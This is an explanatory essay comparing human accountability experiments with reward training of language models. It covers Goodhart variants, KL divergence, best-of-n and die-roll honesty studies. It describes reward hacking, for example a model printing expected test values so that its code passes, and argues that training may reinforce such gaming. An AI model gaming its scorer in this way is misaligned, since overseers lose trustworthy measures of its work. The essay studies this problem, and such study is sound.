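# Do accountability experiments on people understate how much trained models will game their evaluators?

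## What accountability experiments tested and how models are trained

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify oneself to someone who can reward or penalise. A doctor, for example, expects questions from a review board. Since around 1980, psychologists have studied how this expectation affects people's thinking. They usually give two groups of volunteers the same judgment task, warn one group that they will have to explain themselves, and compare the results.

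Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something that looks similar when they train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They score what the models produce, basing some scores on the final answer and others on the reasoning before it. Because of this resemblance, the older experiments might seem to predict how models will behave. If people reason better when they must explain their reasoning, a model rewarded for its reasoning might also reason better. And since the experiments show little sign of people cheating their evaluators, one might expect little cheating from models.

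That last inference may be wrong, because people respond weakly to many incentives, stop searching once they have something good enough, and often care about being honest. Training reinforces whatever raises the score. The experiments hardly measured cheating at all, which matters when asking whether they understate how far models will go.

### Process, outcome, proxy and gaming

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) takes its definition of accountability from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. Under that definition, people are accountable if they expect to have to justify their beliefs, feelings and actions to others. A narrower definition would also require that the listener can reward or penalise them, because people have nothing to gain by fooling a listener without some such power.

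Evaluators can judge how a person reached a decision, which is process accountability, or how the decision turned out, which is outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the pure forms as extremes, each with minimal regard for the other's criterion, and notes that most real systems mix the two. Supporters of process accountability argue that it is unfair to blame people for results they cannot control. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that process rules turn into ritual, and employees excuse poor results by pointing to the procedures they followed.

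In either case, the evaluator rarely sees the quality she wants and relies on a proxy, a measured score such as a mark, a rating of an explanation, or a count of errors. Gaming means improving the score in ways that do not improve the quality it stands for. A person may game a score deliberately or drift into habits that happen to improve it, and the term applies to models whether or not they have anything like intentions. In reward hacking, a model games the reward it is trained on or the score it is given.

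Suppose a teacher marks essays partly by the number of works they cite, and a pupil adds five books she has not opened. She has gamed the mark, but how much she games it is a separate question, since she could have added fifty. Whether the essay suffers is a third question. It may be no worse than before, or much worse if she spent the evening collecting titles. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others, and treating "the score went up and the work did not" as a single finding causes a good deal of confusion.

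### Answering to a known audience and an unknown one

The experiment closest to the question of gaming concerns political opinions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some subjects answered anonymously. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these knew nothing about their partner, while others had heard that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half the subjects wrote down their private thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

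The team predicted that people who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, would save effort by adopting a position the audience finds acceptable. People who do not know what the audience thinks would think of objections in advance, because they cannot tell which ones are coming. People who have already taken a stand would spend their effort defending it.

The results largely fitted the predictions. Among subjects who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, anonymous subjects averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal. Those facing a liberal averaged 5.49, and those facing a conservative averaged 4.37. Thinking changed most when the partner's views were unknown. The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many distinct considerations a subject recognised and how well the subject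 connected them. Anonymous subjects averaged 1.56, and those facing an unknown partner averaged 2.05. The effect reversed among subjects who had already stated a position. In that group, anonymous subjects averaged 1.64 and those facing an unknown partner averaged 1.39.

If the quality being judged is an honest report of one's view, then telling a liberal what a liberal wants to hear is clearly gaming. But subjects' private thoughts shifted too, even though the experimenters had promised to keep them confidential. Subjects facing a liberal listed 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, against 0.78 among anonymous subjects. When Tetlock and colleagues controlled statistically for these thoughts, the shift in stated opinion shrank but didn't disappear. They also found no reliable shift among subjects who gave their opinions before writing anything. They think subjects tried to see the issue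 from the partner's point of view and were partly persuaded. Some of the 1.12-point difference between the two audiences is therefore flattery and some is a change of mind, but the design doesn't show how much of each.

Subjects also moved only a modest distance along the scale. On average they stayed far from the end, though nothing stopped them from reaching it. But only a stranger's approval in one conversation was at stake.

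### Process against outcome in the laboratory

Whether subjects know the audience's views also matters for most of the later work. Patil and colleagues point out that in most experiments on process accountability, the experimenters don't tell subjects which procedures the evaluators consider good. Subjects under outcome accountability, by contrast, are often told exactly how the experimenters will score them, for instance by comparing their answers with a statistical model's predictions. The opinion study suggests that people think hardest when they don't know the standard, so some of the benefit credited to process accountability may come from the secrecy.

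Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published the classic comparison of process and outcome accountability, *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, in 1996. Their subjects judged other people's attitudes from information about them. Process accountability led subjects to use more of the information, while outcome accountability mostly added noise to their judgments. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no guidance.

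The benefit of process accountability was narrower than later summaries suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues report that overall accuracy did not improve. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, improved in one experiment, and discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently, improved in another. Accountable subjects also used more information, including irrelevant information. This may be sensible for someone about to face an interviewer whose preferences are unknown, because mentioning everything looks thorough.

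De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked when the advantage holds. They ran three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several visible attributes, or cues. In an elemental task the cues add up, as when each extra room adds a fixed amount to the price of a house. In a configural task they interact, as when two medicines are harmless separately but dangerous together. People can solve elemental tasks by working out a weight for each cue, but for configural tasks it often works better to remember similar past cases.

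Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on the elemental tasks, but not on the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues suggest that having to explain oneself sharpens the analysis of cues but doesn't change memory for cases. Patil and colleagues say that outcome accountability increased performance on the configural tasks, while Hoffmann and colleagues say that accuracy did not differ between the two conditions, which is closer to what de Langhe and colleagues claim.

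These studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability. A gap between the two could mean that process accountability helps or that outcome accountability hurts, so Hoffmann and colleagues added groups that did not have to justify anything. Their subjects estimated the toxicity of drawings of bugs from four features: legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features' effects on toxicity interacted in the first experiment, with 144 people in Berlin, and added up in the second, with 110 people in Basel. Each person made 250 estimates and saw the correct value after each one. After 20 randomly chosen estimates, subjects in the justification group had to write an explanation good enough for someone else to reach the same estimate. All subjects then judged 15 new bugs four times each, without feedback.

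Justification made no detectable difference to accuracy. With interacting features, the average error on the new bugs was 6.2 units on a 50-unit scale for people who justified themselves and 5.5 for the control group. With additive features, the averages were 6.2 and 5.8. The team had expected an improvement in the second experiment, but its final-test data were about eleven times more likely if justification gave no benefit than if it did (a Bayes factor of about 11). People did not change their method either. In the first experiment, 49 per cent of the justification group and 44 per cent of the control group weighed up cues. In the second, the figures were 78 and 87 per cent. The only visible effect was a small drop in confidence on the trials with a written explanation.

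Two raters also scored the written justifications for how much information they contained, and these scores were unrelated to how well the writers judged bugs (correlations of −0.03 and 0.16). Nobody in the experiment had much reason to exploit this, but an evaluator who rewarded informative justifications would have been rewarding something only loosely connected to accuracy.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their null result differs from the earlier findings. Outcome accountability may do harm, which would make process accountability look good by comparison, or 20 explanations in 250 trials may have been too light a demand. They add that every group earned points for accuracy, so even the control group was to some degree accountable for outcomes. The laboratory record as a whole fits the description in *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume from the US National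 Academies, of an "initially confusing patchwork quilt of findings".

### Ten months of forecasting

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two and give subjects little chance to learn which behavior is rewarded. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer study, conducted in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015 and was sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 forecasters, most of them highly educated, put probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

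All the forecasters took the same 90-minute training in good practice. The team then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Outcome-accountable forecasters were judged only on accuracy. Process-accountable forecasters were judged on the quality of their method and were assured that bad luck on a question would not count against them. A hybrid group was judged equally on both.

The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it occurs. On any single question, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

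Half of the process score came from a formula based on behaviours that the team had found correlated with accuracy in three earlier years of the tournament: forecasts per question, links in the written explanations, clicks on news stories, and the number of comments a forecaster marked as especially useful. The other half came from fellow forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the explanations from one to five for usefulness and for insightful use of the training. Each explanation received about eleven ratings on average.

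When the team averaged the forecasts within each group, outcome accountability did best with a mean Brier score of 0.277, followed by the hybrid at 0.297 and process accountability at 0.330. Among individual forecasters, the difference between outcome and process was smaller and only just significant. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions early in the year, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues think people who answer for results are quicker to drop a rule that has stopped working than people who answer for method.

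The paper also reports that forecasters with no accountability did far worse than outcome-accountable ones on a separate platform, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. This comparison is weaker because the unaccountable forecasters had received no training and, by the paper's own account, were not randomly assigned to that condition. As evidence that training was not the cause, the paper shows that trained and untrained outcome-accountable forecasters in the main tournament were equally accurate. This helps with the difference in training but not with the lack of random assignment.

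Forecasters under process accountability wrote more persuasive explanations than those under outcome accountability. Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6 per cent of the process group's explanations, against 8.2 per cent of the outcome group's. When raters changed their forecasts, they moved closer to the truth 85 per cent of the time, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the explanation.

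This could count as gaming if the evaluator wanted accurate forecasts from the writers, because the rated half of the score rewarded something that did not deliver them. But if she wanted useful explanations, she got more of them, and readers benefited. The results are at least as consistent with harmless hard work as with gaming.

### What a subject could have gained by gaming

The table shows what a subject in each study could gain by fooling the evaluator, how much opportunity she had to learn how, and whether anyone checked.

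| Study | Possible gain from fooling the evaluator | Rounds and feedback | Measure of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | A stranger's approval in one conversation | One session, no feedback before answering | None as such; the shift in stated opinion comes closest |
| Siegel-Jacobs and Yates | A good impression in an interview (process) or a cash bonus (outcome) | Laboratory sessions with little opportunity to learn | None |
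| de Langhe and colleagues | A good impression in an interview (process) or a cash bonus (outcome) | Repeated judgments, with earlier cases to learn from | None |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Better odds of winning a €50 voucher | 250 estimates with feedback on accuracy; 20 explanations with none | None |
| Chang and colleagues | A higher process score, or a better accuracy score and ranking | Ten months; process scores monthly, accuracy scores about three times a month | None; one footnote on invalid comments |

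The last column is nearly empty, partly because the researchers were studying judgment and took care that gaming would not spoil their data. In the bug experiment, a subject's chance of winning the voucher rose with how closely another person could reproduce the subject's estimate from the explanation. Subjects could have gamed this by writing the estimate in the explanation, but the instructions forbade it on pain of exclusion from the draw, and the experimenters blanked out any numbers that still appeared before the rater saw the text. These precautions are good practice in a study of accuracy, but they remove the evidence of how many subjects would have tried the trick. Subjects also had little incentive to game the task, since a perfect estimate earned half a euro cent in the Berlin version.

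The forecasting tournament offered more room for gaming. Links, clicks and comments are easy to produce in bulk without thinking harder about the questions. But forecasters learned only in general terms how the formula worked and never saw the exact variables. The team also put each count on a logarithmic scale, so each additional link was worth less than the last. The Brier score, which measured accuracy, gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. They could still have improved the average score they saw by choosing easy questions, because it covered only the questions they attempted. Chang and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in their analysis, which protects their comparison between groups but doesn't show whether anyone chose questions that way.

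The study's closest thing to a count of gaming is in a footnote. Forecasters could label their own comments as especially useful, and some submitted comments containing only text from a pull-down menu. The team excluded these comments and reported that one forecaster had written about 60 per cent of them. This is weak evidence, since that person may have misunderstood the form, but a group average can hide one person who games the system persistently.

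The behaviours in the process formula had correlated with accuracy in years when nobody's score depended on them. Once they counted, forecasters may have spent time on links and comments that they would otherwise have spent on forecasting, which would help explain why the process group fell behind. The published results cannot rule this out. However, forecasters who reported using the recommended techniques were more accurate in all three groups, so at least that association survived the change in incentives. A direct test would compare explanations written for a score with explanations written when no score was at stake, and check whether the scored ones contained more padding.

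The small amount of gaming in these reports has two possible sources. Part of it comes from the experiments, which had secret criteria, trivial stakes, few rounds and rules against the easy tricks, and which made no attempt to count gaming. Part may come from people, who tire, are what Tetlock and colleagues call "cognitive misers", and may dislike deceiving others. A researcher could fix the design by publishing the scoring formula, paying serious money for a high score and running a thousand rounds, but the subjects would still get bored and some would still refuse to cheat.

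The limited gaming in these experiments can support a claim that models will game more than people do only if it reflects something about people themselves. If flaws in the experiments' design fully explain it, the experiments understate gaming by people too, and the lesson is to run better experiments. The studies in the table cannot separate these explanations. Separating them requires research in which subjects knew how to cheat, could profit from it, and left a trace when they did. Such research comes mostly from outside the accountability literature.

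### How reward training works

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Multiplying the probabilities of each piece in a response gives the probability that the model will produce that response to a given request. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Before training with rewards begins, developers train the model to predict a huge quantity of human writing, so the policy starts out producing passable answers to many requests and poor ones to others.

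Reward training then repeats a cycle. The policy generates several responses to the same request, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An update adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next cycle starts from the updated policy.

For an arithmetic problem, for example, the system generates eight attempts, and a checking program compares each final answer with the correct one. The three attempts that match receive a 1, and the other five receive a 0. After the update, the system is slightly more likely to produce the kind of text that appeared in the three successful attempts. Developers repeat this cycle over very many requests, and the small changes accumulate.

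For mathematics and programming, the score can often come from a program that checks the result. For open-ended requests, developers commonly use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses a human rater would prefer. Both methods usually score the finished response, so they correspond to outcome accountability. A process reward, which is given for the steps of reasoning as well as the final answer, corresponds to process accountability. All of these scores are proxies. The program checks the result but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound, and the reward model estimates what a rater would prefer, which can differ from what is true or useful.

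Suppose the task is to write a program, and the score is the share of tests it passes. One response solves the problem. Another looks up the values the tests expect and prints them. Both pass every test, so the update makes both more likely. Nothing in the cycle records how a response got its score. Developers can change the scoring, hide the tests or penalise such tricks when they spot them, and a trick that the policy never produces is never rewarded. But when the policy does produce a trick and the scorer misses it, the update reinforces it just as it does other high-scoring responses.

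Accountability and reward training are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. Accountability affects behavior in advance, when a person hears that someone will judge her, imagines the encounter, and adjusts. She may misread the evaluator or decide that the matter isn't worth the trouble. Reward training changes a model after it has acted, and the model doesn't have to know that a score exists, want a high one, or have any idea of the evaluator. The accountability experiments are a closer comparison when an already trained model reads in its instructions that someone will grade its work. It may then game the grade much as a person might, and how readily it does so will depend partly on which tendencies its training strengthened.

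### The argument in steps

With both sides described, the case for thinking that the experiments understate gaming comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People take only part of the gain that gaming offers them. They leave some of it because they do not find it or do not think it worth the effort, and some because they would rather not deceive. The accountability experiments are compatible with this premise but do little to establish it, having offered so little to gain.

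2. Training reinforces whatever earns reward. If a response games the score and the scorer does not notice, the update makes that response more likely. The premise is about the direction of the pressure; how often a model stumbles on such responses to begin with is a further question.

3. Stronger optimization widens the gap between score and quality. Optimization strength is how far a process moves behaviour towards whatever scores highest on the proxy. The claim is that a light push mostly brings out good work and a hard push brings out work that merely scores well. It could be true of some proxies and false of others: where honest forecasting is the best way to a good Brier score, for instance, pushing harder on the score does not reward dishonesty.

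4. Trained models lack the restraint that people have. This is the premise most open to dispute, because models learn from human writing and developers also train them to be honest, so some restraint may survive the pressure of reward or come from training itself.

5. So a prediction about gaming by trained models that rests on the accountability experiments will be too low. The conclusion concerns how much gaming to expect. It would not follow that the gamed work is worse than the work the same model would otherwise have done.

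## What optimization strength means

The argument's third premise is that stronger optimization widens the gap between score and quality. Testing it requires a definition of "stronger" that applies to both a volunteer in an experiment and a model in training.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formalizes the idea that a stronger process moves behaviour further towards the highest scores. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a probability distribution over possible outcomes, a target, and a number k for its power, and returns a new distribution. If k is zero, the distribution stays the same. As k grows without limit, the average value of the target approaches the highest value of any outcome. The definition doesn't specify how the probabilities shift, so a person choosing her words, an editor discarding weak drafts and a training run adjusting a model can all count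 as optimizers.

### Four parts of optimization strength

How far behaviour moves depends on how much a reward changes behaviour, how many alternatives the process tries, how reliably it keeps the successful ones, and how long it goes on. "Pressure" is not a single quantity, because a process can be strong in one of these respects and weak in the others.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that raises the score. Subjects in the bug experiment described earlier wrote 20 explanations each, so at this rate each subject would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing the trick at least once. A training run that generates eight responses to each of 10,000 requests would produce it about 80 times.

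A trick that games the evaluator matters only if its success changes what the model does later. Suppose the trick starts in about 1 response per thousand, and each round of training raises its odds by 1 per cent. After 100 rounds, it appears in fewer than 3 responses per thousand. After 1,000 rounds, it appears in about 95 per cent of responses. If half of each gain fades before the next round, so the odds grow by only 0.5 per cent each time, the trick appears in about 13 per cent of responses after 1,000 rounds. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a weak response to reward can produce a large change when a process retains its gains and runs for many rounds.

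In the accountability experiments, optimization was weak in most of these respects, regardless of what the subjects were like. The people who judged toxic bugs never learned which explanations had worked, and the forecasters received only about ten process scores.

### Capability, incentives and intentions

A capable agent can do a task well, or game it well, if something moves it to. Capability therefore affects what a given amount of optimization achieves, but it doesn't determine the amount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger model started with better answers and improved less. The gap between its proxy score and its quality was almost the same as the smaller model's, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance from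 its starting behavior. Gao and colleagues infer that larger models do not apply more optimization to the reward model. They tested only two sizes, so the finding shows that capability can increase without optimization strength increasing, but not whether this is usual.

Some theoretical work ties optimization strength more closely to capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a parameter for optimization pressure and treats lower pressure as a tighter constraint on what the agent can do. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed proxy causes a catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained agent can use a flawed proxy to improve on present performance. In this model, capability limits how strongly the agent can optimize.

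The size of the incentive is also separate from optimization strength. If an editor keeps the highest-scoring of ten drafts, multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change which draft is kept. Size does matter in other arrangements. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and multiplying the reward by ten then has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. With people, a larger prize may change behaviour greatly or hardly at all, and only an experiment can show which.

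Strong optimization also requires no intention to cheat. If the editor's scores contain errors, she will tend to pick drafts she has scored too highly, even when every writer is honest.

### Two yardsticks and a die

A die-rolling game shows how to measure optimization strength. A player rolls a die in private and reports the result. The six possible reports pay 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 cents. Honest players average 50 cents because all six rolls are equally likely. In such experiments, with payoffs rescaled to this range, people average about 62 cents.

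One way to measure optimization strength is the share of the available gain that players take. Someone who always claimed the dollar would earn on average 50 cents more than an honest player. People earn 12 cents more than an honest player, or 24 per cent of the available gain. A player who secretly rolled twice and reported the better roll would average 69 cents and take 39 per cent of the gain, so the typical result reflects weaker optimization than choosing the better of two rolls.

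This measure is easy to understand, but it requires a known maximum. An essay score or a reward model's rating may have no obvious maximum, and then nobody can calculate a share of it.

The other yardstick is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If q is the original probability of each option and p is the new one, then

KL = the sum over all options of p × ln(p/q).

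The divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 when the reports have the same distribution as honest rolls. A player who always claims the dollar raises the probability of that report from 1/6 to 1, so the divergence is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, which is the largest value any pattern of reports can produce.

Many patterns of reporting average 62 cents, and they differ in divergence. The one with the smallest divergence multiplies each report's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its payoff. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives this result for optimization in general. In the die game, each report becomes about 1.24 times as likely as the one paying 20 cents less, so the worst report has a probability of about 9 per cent and the best about 27 per cent. The divergence is about 0.06 nats.

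Suppose instead that 24 per cent of players always claim the dollar and everyone else is honest. The average is again 62 cents, but the group's reports have moved by about 0.12 nats. Measured player by player, the movement averages 0.43 nats, because each liar has moved 1.79 nats and the honest players haven't moved at all. So 0.06 nats is the least movement that could explain the earnings, and we can't tell from a group average whether many people exaggerated slightly or a few lied as much as they could.

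In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an older measure: the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random choice would do at least as well. Honest reporting has a one in six chance of claiming the dollar, so claiming it scores 2.6 bits, or 1.79 nats. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A solution that takes ten thousand more bits to find may be only slightly better. The same objection applies to KL divergence, which measures how much behaviour changed but not how much was gained. The share of the gain measures the benefit but not how much behaviour had to change to get it, so it is useful alongside KL divergence.

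### Drawing n responses and keeping the best

One of the simplest ways to optimize a language model's output is best-of-n. The system draws n responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself does not change, but the responses that reach the user now follow a different distribution. The standard formula for the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that it outscores. Single responses are spread evenly over this range, while the best of n has density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n responses, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-2 therefore moves the distribution by 0.19 nats, best-of-16 by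 1.84 and best-of-1,000 by 5.91. When n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so the number of draws grows much faster than the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More draws can at most make the system always pick the better output, which takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound and extends the approach to other measures of distance between distributions.

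The same problem arises with the die. For a player who keeps the best of 16 rolls, the formula gives 1.84 nats, but the true figure is about 1.57. The formula's result is even higher than the 1.79 nats for a player who claims the dollar every time. Long written answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually more accurate for them.

### Why nats do not transfer between tasks or methods

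People move 0.06 nats in a die game and best-of-1,000 moves a language model 5.9 nats, but comparing these figures is meaningless, so they don't show that the model is under about a hundred times as much optimization.

The number of nats needed for complete exploitation depends on how many options there are. It takes 1.79 nats to always roll the top number on a six-sided die and 6.9 on a thousand-sided one, although the player takes the whole gain in both cases. A model can also move in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. If it switches from British to American spelling, it may move a long way in nats while its score stays the same. Kwa and colleagues used a search program to find a string of text that a particular reward model rated highly but a chatbot would almost never write. If the chatbot produced this string 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved as before, it would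 move by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.03.

A small divergence can also come with a large gain in average score. Suppose a response that appears once in 100,000 earns 10,000 points, while the rest earn almost nothing. Raising its frequency to once in 1,000 adds about 10 points to the average but produces a divergence of less than 0.004 nats. A developer who tracked only the divergence would think almost nothing had changed.

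Gao and colleagues found that training with rewards used far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement or decline in quality. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, while each step of training builds on the previous one. They conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between methods, though it gives clean trends within a single method. It is even less suitable for comparing people with models. The share of the available gain that each captures is a better measure, provided that both face the same payoffs and the maximum gain is known.

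### Selection that never lowers quality

In the die game, the only way to earn more than an honest player is to misreport. Most real work also offers honest ways to raise a score, so an evaluator wants to know how much of an increase comes from better work.

Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

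| Responses drawn | KL in nats | Average score of the winner | Average quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality and error contribute equally to the winner's score because they vary equally. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for this model, which is that quality's share of the gain equals its variance divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the error's standard deviation were half as large, quality's share would be 80 per cent.

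The gap nearly doubles between 16 draws and 1,000, as the third premise predicts, but the work also keeps getting better. Because of the error, the response the evaluator picks from 1,000 averages 2.29 in quality, instead of the 3.24 she would get if she could see quality directly. She is still much better off than if she had taken a response at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of result benign. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the benign case, the score becomes less informative among the top responses, but average quality still rises with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that both remain true when quality and error are correlated, as long as quality varies more than the error does. In the example, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71 over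 all responses but only about 0.25 among those scoring above 4.6.

Some definitions exclude this case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses "reward hacking" only for optimization that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective. Under that definition, a growing gap would not be evidence of reward hacking unless someone also showed that the work got worse.

### How quality can fall

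Stronger selection would lower quality only if something in the example changed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the relation between a proxy and a goal. The table shows the regressional variant, where choosing a high score also means choosing an error that inflates it. This happens with any imperfect measure. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, it only makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests.

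Errors with heavy tails make regressional Goodhart much worse. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a case in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In one version, the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x^2.5. A perfect response is then about 75 per cent more likely than a worthless one to score above 5, but only about 5 per cent more likely to score above 50, because a score that high is almost entirely error. As selection tightens, the average quality of the selected responses first rises and then falls back to its level before selection.

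The shape of the error's tail therefore matters more than its average size. With an exponential tail, quality rises and then levels off as selection tightens. If quality follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores come mostly from excellent work, and the proxy stays reliable. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation with quality may not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent, roughly the best of seven.

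Kwa and colleagues reached a similar result for language models trained with a penalty on KL divergence. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to its starting behaviour and being no more useful. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. They tested two public reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Heavy tails are therefore not an obvious explanation for the drops in quality that researchers have measured in training.

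Those falls may occur because the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. An extremely high score is therefore more likely to belong to a middling response with a large error in its favor than to a very good one. They state that average quality returns to its starting level as the score rises without limit. On their numbers, it seems to settle at the top of the middling range instead, but either way it eventually stops improving. Outcomes can be worse if the worst responses have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed such a case, in which stronger selection drives quality down to its minimum, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed another in which quality falls without limit.

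Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches responses unlike any used to check the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even where the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues think this variant explains most of the decline in their experiments, where quality rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed.

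Limited resources can produce the same curve. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world with two valuable features, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and the proxy measures only x. Starting from 3 of each, an optimizer can raise x to about 3.6 without changing y, which lifts the total from 6 to about 6.6. Raising x further requires reducing y. When x reaches its maximum of about 4.25, y is 0, so the total is also about 4.25, less than at the start. If the world had started with 2 of each, the same end point would have been a slight improvement on the original total of 4. Whether full optimization does harm therefore depends partly on how much value the world had at the start.

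In causal Goodhart, the optimizer changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve learning. The forecasting tournament had a milder version of this risk, because forecasters could add links for the sake of a score without improving their forecasts.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own that exploits the evaluator's measure. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The system in the table above can only pick from errors that occur by chance, but an agent that seeks out errors can create more of them. Imagine a writer with ten hours, in which each hour of research adds half a point to both quality and score, while each hour of padding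 adds a full point to the score alone. If she cares only about the score, she will spend all ten hours on padding and hand in a worthless essay that scores 10, when ten hours of research would have scored 5. A training process that reinforces whatever scored well could produce the same division of effort without any intent to game the score.

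## Why people leave gains from gaming untaken

The argument's first premise is that people take only part of what they could gain by gaming. The private die roll from the last section tests this well because the player can see at once that reporting the top number pays most, nobody can catch her lying, and too many high numbers in a large group show that some people lied.

A player who rolls a 2 and reports it gives up money, and she may do so for several reasons. Money may have little effect on what she does, in which case she will not work harder for more of it either. She may be satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, and she will then cheat if a cheat is the first such option she finds. Or she may have an intrinsic motive, a reason for acting that does not depend on the evaluator's reward, such as caring about honesty. If she cares about honesty, she will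 refuse a cheat even when it is obvious and takes no effort.

### Reporting a die that nobody else can see

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies in which people privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or drew from an urn, then reported the result for money. The data cover 429 treatments (versions of the experiment) and 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. More than half the subjects were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns.

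To compare games with different prizes, Abeler and colleagues scored each report from −1 for the worst-paid result to 1 for the best-paid, with 0 as the average payoff from honest reporting. Someone who cared only about money would always score 1. The average was 0.234, so subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This average weights every decision equally, so people who reported many times count more. Weighting every subject equally raises the average to 0.321 and lowers the share given up to about two-thirds.

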